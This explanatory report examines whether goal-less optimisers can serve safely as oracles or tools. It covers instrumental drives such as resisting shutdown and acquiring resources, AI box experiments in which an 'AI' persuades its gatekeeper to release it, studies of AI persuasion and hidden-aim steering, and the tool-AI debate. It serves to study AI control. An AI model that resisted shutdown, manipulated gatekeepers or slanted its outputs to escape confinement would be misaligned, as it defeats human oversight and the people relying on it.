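# Can a powerful optimiser without goals or self-modification be used safely as an oracle or tool?

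## The question and its terms

In AI research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The idea came from concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. People might be unable to stop such a system once it began to act, so some researchers proposed building one that never acts. A related proposal, tool AI, removes the system's goals as well. It would be very good at searching, predicting or planning, and would show its results to a person. Critics doubt that such a system can exist, or that it would be harmless if it did. Some of this disagreement is substantive, and some arises because people have different kinds of system in mind.

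Two very different systems could be given the request "find a cure for this disease". The first is a mind on a sealed computer that knows more medicine than any doctor and wants to get out, but can only type to a person at a terminal. The second is a search program that generates millions of candidate molecules, scores each for how strongly it should act on the disease and how little it should harm the rest of the body, prints the twenty best, and stops. The program has no desire to get out or to cure anyone.

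The confined mind and the search program might print the same molecule, but judging whether each is safe to use requires different questions. The confined mind can use its answers for purposes of its own. It might provide a real cure to earn trust before a less innocent request, or a false one that requires a laboratory to make something the mind can exploit. The user therefore has to ask whether the confinement will hold, whether anyone can resist such a persuasive mind, and how to check the cure without relying on anything the mind says. The search program has no such purposes. If its list kills people, the likely reason is that the score left something out, such as a side effect that takes ten years to appear, or that somebody misused the list. Stronger confinement would help with neither problem. It is also possible that the description was wrong and the program does have goals.

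### Terms

A program that draws up a school timetable is an *optimiser*, a process that searches many possible outputs and selects one that scores well on some measure. That measure is its *criterion*, in this case perhaps the number of clashes between lessons. A *goal*, in this report, is a preference about how the world turns out that guides what a system does. The program has a criterion but no goal. It does nothing to make the school adopt the timetable it selects, and it would select the same one even if every teacher were going to ignore it. A deputy head who wants a term without clashes does have a goal. She argues for her draft, and if a colleague is likely to block it, she finds a way round the colleague. She is an *agent*, a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal.

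An *oracle* only answers questions, and it may or may not have goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the pocket calculator as an example of an oracle that already outperforms people in a narrow field. A *tool* computes and displays results for a person to use, with no goal of its own. Google Maps, the stock example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next, as a taxi driver does. A *box* is any arrangement that cuts a system off from the world except for a controlled channel. An examination hall is a box because candidates can send out only their answer papers. *Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or design. A phone that wrote its own software update would be modifying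 itself, but one that only installs its maker's update is not.

Bostrom's book sorts possible superintelligences into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. If asked for a cure for a disease, an oracle would reply with a drug's formula. A genie would manufacture the drug, get it to the patients and wait for its next order. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing aims that may be long-range. It might have started on the disease before anyone asked, and would go on managing public health afterwards as it judged best. A tool would display a ranked list of candidate drugs with their scores.

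Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that these four types differ on at least two scales: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. An oracle is defined by its output and a tool by its internal workings, so one machine can be both. As Grace summarises him, Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool or a rational agent constrained to answering questions. He also thought that each type could more or less do the work of the others, so the choice among them is about control. He thought a genie was worse than an oracle, because anyone who means to confine a genie heavily might as well ask it for blueprints instead of actions. But he thought the overall order of safety was less obvious than it seems.

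The word "oracle" has caused much confusion. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a kind of genie and notes that people often assume they are boxed, and so treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as one subject. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, tried to separate the term's meanings. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, describes his division of oracles into two kinds. The first kind are goal-driven agents whose goal is to supply the information people ask for. Their answers still affect the world, so they are safe only if their goals are fully compatible with human ones, and a designer who could achieve that would not need to stop at an oracle. The second kind are systems that only calculate outputs from inputs. These are advisors, which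 say what people ought to do; question-answerers; and predictors, which take a body of data and return probabilities for future data. Before this division, the confined mind and the search program would both have been called oracles.

Bostrom defined a "tool" as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", in a table that a commenter quotes under Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014). The weakness of this definition is that it describes what the designers intended and leaves open how the finished system behaves. When a system's rules are learned in training rather than written line by line, it can behave in ways its designers did not intend.

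### Why the goal looks like the dangerous part

Even a harmless goal can make a machine dangerous. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, he used the example of a robot that plays chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Such a robot has reason to avoid being switched off, which by its own standard is about the worst thing it could allow, because it would play no more chess. It also has reason to copy itself onto other machines, which would keep the games going, and to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, which allow more and better chess, as they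 allow more of almost anything. It has reason to modify itself, because better software improves every later game. It also has reason to guard its goal against change, because if it came to prefer draughts, it would stop serving the goal it has now.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced this argument to the single case of the off switch. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

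Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People have no drive to file tax returns, he pointed out, but failing to file one gets in the way of most other plans. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes the combination as humility about a superintelligence's ends without humility about its means. If both theses hold, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to have decent aims, and even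 a silly aim gives it a reason to compete with people for resources and to stop them from switching it off.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent that has a final goal extending some way into the future and could advance that goal if it still existed then. The search program in the cure example has no goals, so switching it off halfway through would not thwart any, and the argument does not apply to it.

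Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, uses much the same idea against the chess example itself. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space its makers defined, so there is no sense in supposing that more computing power would lead the program to step outside that space. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, since none of the moves they search over would stop someone unplugging them. But Omohundro had in mind a robot that acts in the world and has a goal that depends on games of chess continuing to happen there, so being unplugged matters a great deal to that goal. The essay also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, to which its objection might not apply. Which of these two machines an extremely capable chess player would turn out to be remains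 an open question that a definition cannot settle.

Whether a ban on self-modification holds also depends on whether the system has goals. Omohundro expected that a system with a goal, if denied access to its own code, would look for a way around the restriction. It might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer on top of its code and modify that layer. For such a system, the ban is another containment measure and holds only if the others do. A system without goals has no reason of its own to evade the ban, though engineers may still have reasons to lift it.

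Removing the goal therefore seems to remove the danger. One commenter under Grace's notes recalled once thinking that AI without goals was "the perfect antidote" to Omohundro's argument. The commenter wrote that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had since persuaded them that people might try, and fail, to write a program that pursues no goal.

### From confinement to tools

The older of the two ideas is confinement. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler later proposed imposing that docility from outside, through rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought confinement "intrinsically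 impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their houses with only a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a prisoner has nearly two years to think for every minute that passes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about release. He also expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. His thought experiment is forceful, but it assumes that the machine wants to escape.

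During the 2000s people kept proposing a machine that only answers questions, often without knowing that others had already done so. Bostrom suggested the name "oracle", and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the idea as a solution "often proposed". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) in reply to such proposals. He complained that people usually began by saying a question-answerer would not need any goals, and answered that it would need them to decide how to think. By then, role-plays in which a person playing the AI escaped from a box were also part of the argument. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. According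 to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he coined the term "tool AI" there for a system modelled on Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied a month later.

### Four questions in one

"Could we use it safely?" combines several questions that rest on different kinds of evidence. One is whether people can confine a system that has goals. Vinge asked this, and the answer depends on physical containment, communication channels and the operator's weaknesses. Even a completely convincing answer would not settle whether anyone needs to build a system that must be confined.

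Whether a powerful system can have no goals depends on how it works inside. Yudkowsky doubted that one can, arguing that finding a good answer among all possible answers takes very strong optimisation, whatever one calls it. In the vocabulary above, this shows that an oracle needs a criterion, but it would take a further argument to show that it must have a goal. The difference matters for safety. LessWrong's entry extends the reasoning to an oracle that turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer a question more accurately. An oracle might do that if its goal were for the world to contain more of its own correct beliefs, but one that only ranks candidate answers by probability has no such reason.

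Suppose the doubters are wrong, and somebody builds a powerful search program that has no goals. Could it still do harm? Bostrom granted that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended. A user acting in good faith might also cause harm by following an answer without understanding its consequences.

A system that starts as a tool may not remain one. Grace argued that tools keep a person in every decision, and that because people may be slow and scarce compared with the machines, owners come under strong pressure to automate the decisions too. For example, a laboratory that no longer wanted to review lists of twenty molecules could connect the search program to its synthesis equipment and let it test the top candidate, score the result and try again. The search code would be unchanged, but the combined system would now act in the world and choose its next step based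 on the results.

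## The AI box experiments and what they show

Even a perfectly sealed computer has a *gatekeeper*, someone outside who can unseal it. In Vinge's thought experiment, the prisoner's masters were the weak point, so a better lock would not have helped them. In 2002, Yudkowsky turned this worry into a two-person game.

Yudkowsky often heard people propose that programmers keep an AI in a box until they were convinced it was safe. He answered that a mind much better than theirs would simply convince them. People usually replied that a person can always say no, so he offered to play the AI himself. He and a volunteer would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the volunteer could resolve beforehand to believe anything. Yudkowsky would pay the volunteer ten dollars if he was still in the box at the end.

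### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after two games had been played. Before those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Most of the rules limit the game to testing one narrow claim, that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

The person playing the AI may not offer or threaten anything real. They can promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but not a hundred dollars after the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting them to accept something a real AI could use to escape, such as a blueprint for a nanotechnology device. In this respect the AI player has a harder task than a real AI, which could escape by any means it found.

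The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, since otherwise the game would test only whether people can ignore a screen. The gatekeeper also can't stall by making demands that nobody could act out. If they ask for a cure for cancer, the players pretend that the AI has supplied one, and if they want a week to think, the players pretend that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests the machine or reads its code, the AI player decides what they find, on the assumption that a superintelligence could manipulate the evidence about itself. The gatekeeper doesn't have to care about any of this, and may be illogical, drop out of character or refuse everything. The rules are meant to give the AI player a chance to be heard, because the gatekeeper claimed that nothing they heard could persuade them.

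A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI, and may not consult friends or make the AI player face a committee. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought anyone who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them.

Yudkowsky did not claim that the game was fair. He meant it to settle a dispute, and it could do that even if one side had no chance of winning. By the time he wrote the rules, he would play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine how even a vastly superior mind might persuade them.

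### The record

Yudkowsky's page records the two games of 2002. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) adds three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. LessWrong's entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* mentions 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), the forum user Tuxedage reported one win in each role after an earlier loss. Two defeats and a further win followed. The two most recent reports in the table come from players who lost. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* (2022) is by an AI player, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) is by Datawitch.

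| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| By 2008, three games | Yudkowsky | People who had offered to pay | Thousands of dollars from the gatekeeper on release | Released once, then held twice |
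| By 2020, 26 games | Justin Corwin | People he approached | – | Released in many games, not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | – | – | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | – | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 on release | Held |
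| Later update | Tuxedage | Anonymous | – | Released |
| 2022 | Author of the report | – | – | Held |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

Excluding Corwin's series, the AI player won six of thirteen games. Tuxedage's own count of three wins and three losses includes the game he won as gatekeeper. He wrote in his advice to future players that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly.

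Some gatekeepers who held out were less confident afterwards. Before his game, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning, while Tuxedage put it at 90. Alexei won, but then estimated that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 per cent of the time. The anonymous gatekeeper in Tuxedage's other September defeat raised their estimate from below 1 per cent to 90. SoundLogic, who did release the AI, said when asked later that after a fair bit of thought they no longer stood by the decision, a change of mind that would come too late for a real gatekeeper.

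### From the games to a superintelligence

The usual argument from these games has two premises:

1. A person playing an AI over a text channel has sometimes got a resolute gatekeeper to release it.
2. A superintelligence would be more persuasive than that person.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites the AI box games as evidence that a human gatekeeper is not a reliable barrier against a superintelligence that wants to get out. It recommends that past some level of intelligence, people should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations, and that past a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

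The conclusion is about reliability, so the argument does not depend on the AI player winning often. If each daily session carried an independent one in a hundred chance of release, a gatekeeper would have about one chance in forty of lasting a year. A few sound cases are therefore enough for the first premise, and most objections to the games are about whether any exist.

The players volunteered. Alexei paid $300 mainly to find out how anybody could lose, and Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as his opponents. Somebody who pays to be persuaded may half want it to happen. Defenders of the experiments can reply that confident volunteers are exactly the people who would offer to be gatekeepers for a real AI, and that Corwin recruited his own subjects. I think self-selection mainly makes the win rate less reliable, and some gatekeepers may still have lost while trying to win.

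The record is also selective. A commenter under Datawitch's report suspected that gatekeepers who win as expected don't bother to write it up, and gave their own unreported win as an example. Another remembered an easy win in about 2015. A third offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they would win as gatekeeper, and predicted that nobody would accept. The AI player's six wins in thirteen games therefore probably overstate how often a good human player gets out, and thirteen games would be too few for an estimate anyway.

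Secrecy is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a release so that people would take AI safety more seriously. However, other people read the logs of at least two of Tuxedage's games, including the one against SoundLogic, and confirmed that the players kept to the rules. Datawitch defended the secrecy, writing that the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether there was a bribe. That would address the suspicion of fraud, but it would not let anybody judge whether an argument that worked on a player would also work on someone guarding a real machine.

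There is good reason to doubt that it would. Every gatekeeper in the table knew that no superintelligence was on the other end. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the game to a prison, arguing that Yudkowsky could hardly talk a guard into releasing him from a cell within a few hours, and that guards seldom let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are. The results at higher stakes also support this doubt. Yudkowsky won both games at $10 and $20 but only one of three when thousands were at stake, and Tuxedage lost both games in which his opponents had $750 at stake. The one gatekeeper who gave in to Yudkowsky at high stakes later said he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the money.

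Defenders reply that a cash stake also distorts the game, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when release looks like the right decision within the story. A real gatekeeper would feel temptation as well as fear, since the machine might be able to cure diseases that are killing people. The real job would also last much longer than two hours. These are fair points, and five games for larger sums cannot settle the matter. But the pattern counts against treating the wins in the low-stakes games as typical of how people behave when they have something to lose.

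The ban on consulting others suits the boast the game was designed to test, but it makes the game a poor model of a laboratory, which could require several people to approve a release. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, but none of the games in the table used one. Outside advice seems to help. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model with a hidden aim steered people's decisions 65.4 per cent of the time when they faced it alone, and 30.4 per cent when a second model privately advised them.

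Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, they are a reason to doubt people who say that no text could ever move them, since several such people lost to an ordinary human. Datawitch thought that wins under such handicaps were at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could do the same. A gatekeeper who holds out most of the time may still be worth having alongside other barriers, just as people use locks and passwords that sometimes fail.

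The games also test only one way out of a box, persuading the gatekeeper. In 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory reached real systems from test environments without persuading a gatekeeper.

### Measured persuasion by AI

When Yudkowsky devised the game, a person had to play the AI because no AI system was capable of it. Researchers can now run controlled experiments with thousands of people to measure how persuasive AI systems are. These experiments provide better evidence for the second premise than more box games would.

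Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was either an AI system arguing for the position, a human arguing for it or, as a control, an AI chatting about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. They rated the position again after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes when the partner was trying to persuade them.

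The researchers gave the human debaters a good deal of help. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

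| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement. The most persuasive individual among the laypeople and debaters, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems in the same two experiments. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

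Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This matters for the second premise because, at least for the 2025 and 2026 models in these experiments, superior persuasion depended on how much text the channel let through. That gives some support to proposals for narrow channels, though a superintelligence might not need the extra words.

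The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Fading matters a great deal for elections, but it would do little to make an AI box safer, because the gatekeeper has to give way only once for the AI to get out.

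A smaller experiment comes closer to the situation of a warned gatekeeper. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people. Some earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, and others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. For some quiz takers, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent.

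Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly on the questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false answers, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. So people can learn to distrust a persuasive machine, provided they catch it in an error early enough and have further decisions to make.

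The wider literature is less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02, where zero means none). The results depended heavily on the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. This fits reasonably well with the later finding that the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write like a person, though the meta-analysis pooled few studies.

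All these experiments measure how far a conversation moves ordinary people on questions where they have little to lose. Shifting someone 14 points on a policy scale, or getting them to give away some pence, is very different from persuading a trained operator to release a machine they believe is dangerous. None tested a gatekeeper with real authority, real fear of the consequences and colleagues to consult. They show that present systems, which are far short of superintelligence, already persuade better over text than skilled and well-paid people do under some conditions. The second premise therefore looks stronger than it did in 2002, though it is still doubtful how well the results of the games apply to a real guard.

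### The speaker that wants out

In every box game, the AI has the goal of getting free, so it is an agent in the previous section's sense. It can be called a *persuasive genie* because it can affect the world only by talking to people. The AI player succeeds by choosing words for their effect on the gatekeeper. The drug-search program does not choose its output this way, so its reader has no attempt at persuasion to resist. Even if gatekeepers had lost every box game, that would not be evidence that such a program is dangerous.

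The persuasion experiments depend less on this assumption. The researchers told the models what to argue for, so the results hold whether or not the models wanted anything. They also bear on how well people can judge what a machine tells them, which remains a problem even when the machine has no wish to escape.

In the policy conversations, listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with changes of opinion as true ones. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly when working alone, but only 55.1 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answer. The rules barred them from searching the web, whereas the user of an oracle could normally check an answer against other sources. But if nobody else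 can answer the question, there may be nothing to check the answer against. The user would then have to rely on the same unaided judgement, even if the system's makers had unknowingly selected its answers for being convincing.

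## The proposal to build a tool instead of a confined agent

Most people who argued about the AI box assumed that the machine inside would have goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked why anyone should build such a machine. The institute hoped to work out goals that would be safe to give a superintelligence, which would then act on them. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster under this plan above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it and found no fault. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one depended entirely on an untested theory. He wanted people to be able to look at the machine's plans first and reject the bad ones.

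### Calculate, then display

Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person a summary that includes the action, its probable intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. If he dislikes the route it displays, he can change the settings to get another, or ignore it. The program has no goal that depends on his following the route, so it has no incentive to deceive him. Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, can run as a tool or as an agent. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!* it gave its answers aloud, which Karnofsky counted as an agent mode, but it can also list its top candidates with a score for each and let a person choose.

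If programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step, they can replace the acting step with a display. Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this, and that a machine with general intelligence probably would too. He thought, though without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any out. He accepted that there could be exceptions, such as a human mind copied onto a computer without anybody understanding how it worked. But nobody could install carefully chosen goals in that copy either, so the exception didn't help the institute.

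On this view, saying that a tool wants something is a category error. Its instructions are to do a calculation and then summarise the result, and neither requires it to bring anything about. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive.

People had told Karnofsky that a program must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is itself an action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report this with reasons, and a person can decide whether to collect it. Others had told him that somebody in a race for power would build an agent anyway. He thought this called for security measures against such people, since anyone that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory.

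He also thought a tool could make agents safer. Before anyone gave an agent a goal, the tool could show what pursuing that goal would lead to.

### The pseudocode

The argument is a year older than the essay. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and the emails that followed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on the subject, traces the idea of tool AI to this exchange. Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily mark off a class of powerful AI systems that maximise nothing. Karnofsky replied with a sketch of what he called a "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities across the whole range of human thought. The sketch is in pseudocode, which has the form of a program but leaves the difficult functions unwritten.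 It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a criterion for scoring outcomes. In a route planner, a typed destination becomes a rule that favours quick journeys. Karnofsky assumed that this function would understand a speaker's wishes about as well as a person does.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop that takes possible actions one at a time from a fixed list.
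3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what would happen if someone took that action. The data set is also fixed, though it is larger than any person could work through.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome.
5. An `if` statement compares this score with the best so far. If it is higher, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it.
6. `report($leading_action)` runs once, when the loop has finished. It breaks the winning action into parts and displays what the program predicts for different times and under different assumptions.

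No line carries out the action. The tool also selects the action before it writes the report, so the report's effect on the reader doesn't influence which action it selects.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities that people and computers didn't already have. He expected engineers to build it by working out how people predict things and running the same method on better hardware. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn suspected that the machine would either be well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, and be safe only for that reason, or would really be an oracle. He also pointed out that somebody could easily add a loop that acted on its predictions.

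Tallinn proposed a test for anyone who thought they had a safe oracle. Suppose someone asks it a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Tallinn thought the oracle would obviously prefer a future in which it had the answer, and asked what would stop it from doing damage to get there. Karnofsky said this test sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. But the program in his own sketch, unlike Tallinn's oracle, has no preferences about the future. If a question was too hard for it, it would work through its list and print the best answer it found, however poor.

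Karnofsky called an earlier, two-line version of his machine "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. A greedy person who had the first such machine could use it to design superweapons and take control of the world. But he thought it would be safe with well-meaning users, particularly if they let others put checks on them.

### A component with no motives

Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles had overlooked tools. He found two kinds of oracle in their discussions. One was a hostile AI in a box, which is why the AI box experiment kept coming up. The other had goals that made it want to answer helpfully, and he thought those goals would be about as hard to design as those of a friendly superintelligence. A tool has no goals, so it is neither friendly nor hostile, and it is not trapped in a box.

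The table compares a component that only calculates and displays results with the hostile AI in a box, which is the persuasive genie of the previous section.

| | Persuasive genie | Component with no motives |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Some outcome in the world, which it could pursue better outside the box | Nothing |
| Where harm enters | Answers that it selects for their effect on the reader | A criterion that leaves something out, a wrong prediction, a misleading display, or a user with bad aims |
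| What a box contributes | It leaves the genie only one channel, which the genie can still use to persuade | Very little against the component itself, though it may keep out thieves |
| What a human check contributes | Some protection, but the genie works against the person checking | A good chance of catching mistakes, if the display shows what matters and the person can follow it |

The proposal depends mostly on a person checking the AI's plans. *Tools versus agents*, a short post about Karnofsky's distinction, describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI's criterion for choosing plans favoured the first, an agent would carry it out, whereas a tool would show it to a person, who could reject it. The criterion is equally bad in both cases, but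 the tool's user can notice the problem before anyone gets hurt.

One commenter objected to Karnofsky's account of the word "oracle", writing that discussions going back to 2007 showed it meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, never merely a hostile AI in a box. This seems a fair correction to his picture of the literature, although his essay also mentioned helpful oracles. Another commenter replied that the distinction made little difference to the proposal, because Karnofsky meant his tool to differ from both kinds of AI.

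It is harder to tell which column of the table a given machine belongs in. A machine connected only to a screen can still be an agent. Commenters discussed the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which would need unlimited computing power. One suggested that AIXI would count as a tool if its outputs went only to a monitor. Another replied that it would still be an agent, because it would choose what to display according to how well that served its goals. By this report's definitions, the second commenter was right.

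*Tool/Agent distinction in the light of the AI box experiment*, a post from July 2012, suggested that a tool might come to have goals of its own and slant its results in ways its user would not notice. The user would then be dealing with a persuasive genie without knowing to be on guard. Karnofsky's argument shows that a program has been given no reason to slant its results if its programmers wrote the calculation and the display as separate steps. It does not rule out the problem for every machine that people call a tool.

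### The four missing parts

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accepted that Karnofsky's suggestion might be right. But he argued that it was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for not discussing it, since respected researchers favoured many different solutions and hardly any favoured this one. He also disputed the claim that software normally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

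His main argument was that the pseudocode names four parts without saying how they would work. He called these parts "magical", and explained that he meant only that the pseudocode left their workings unspecified.

The first part has to infer from a typed request what the user really wants. The second models the world well enough to predict the consequences of actions. Karnofsky had at least described what these two parts were supposed to do, though nobody knew how to write them.

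The third part searches for plans. The pseudocode loops over every possible action, which no computer could do for a problem of any significant size. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start with a standard method called A*, which uses estimates of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising routes. Some faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best, not the best route itself. For a general problem, such as how to cure a disease, the result would depend both on the criterion and on which answers the search method could easily generate. So even a user who had written the criterion perfectly would not know what sort of plan to expect. Yudkowsky also argued, from the history of the Rubik's Cube, that a strong enough planner would have to write its own programs.

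Yudkowsky thought a tool could become dangerous in the fourth part, which explains the result to the user. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue outputs a pawn move, and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a score for the position at the end of each. Or suppose a planning program prints a DNA sequence and a prediction that the resulting protein will cure cancer. He doubted that people could verify for themselves even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. Testing the protein in a laboratory would give some protection, but the tests would find only the effects that somebody thought to look for.

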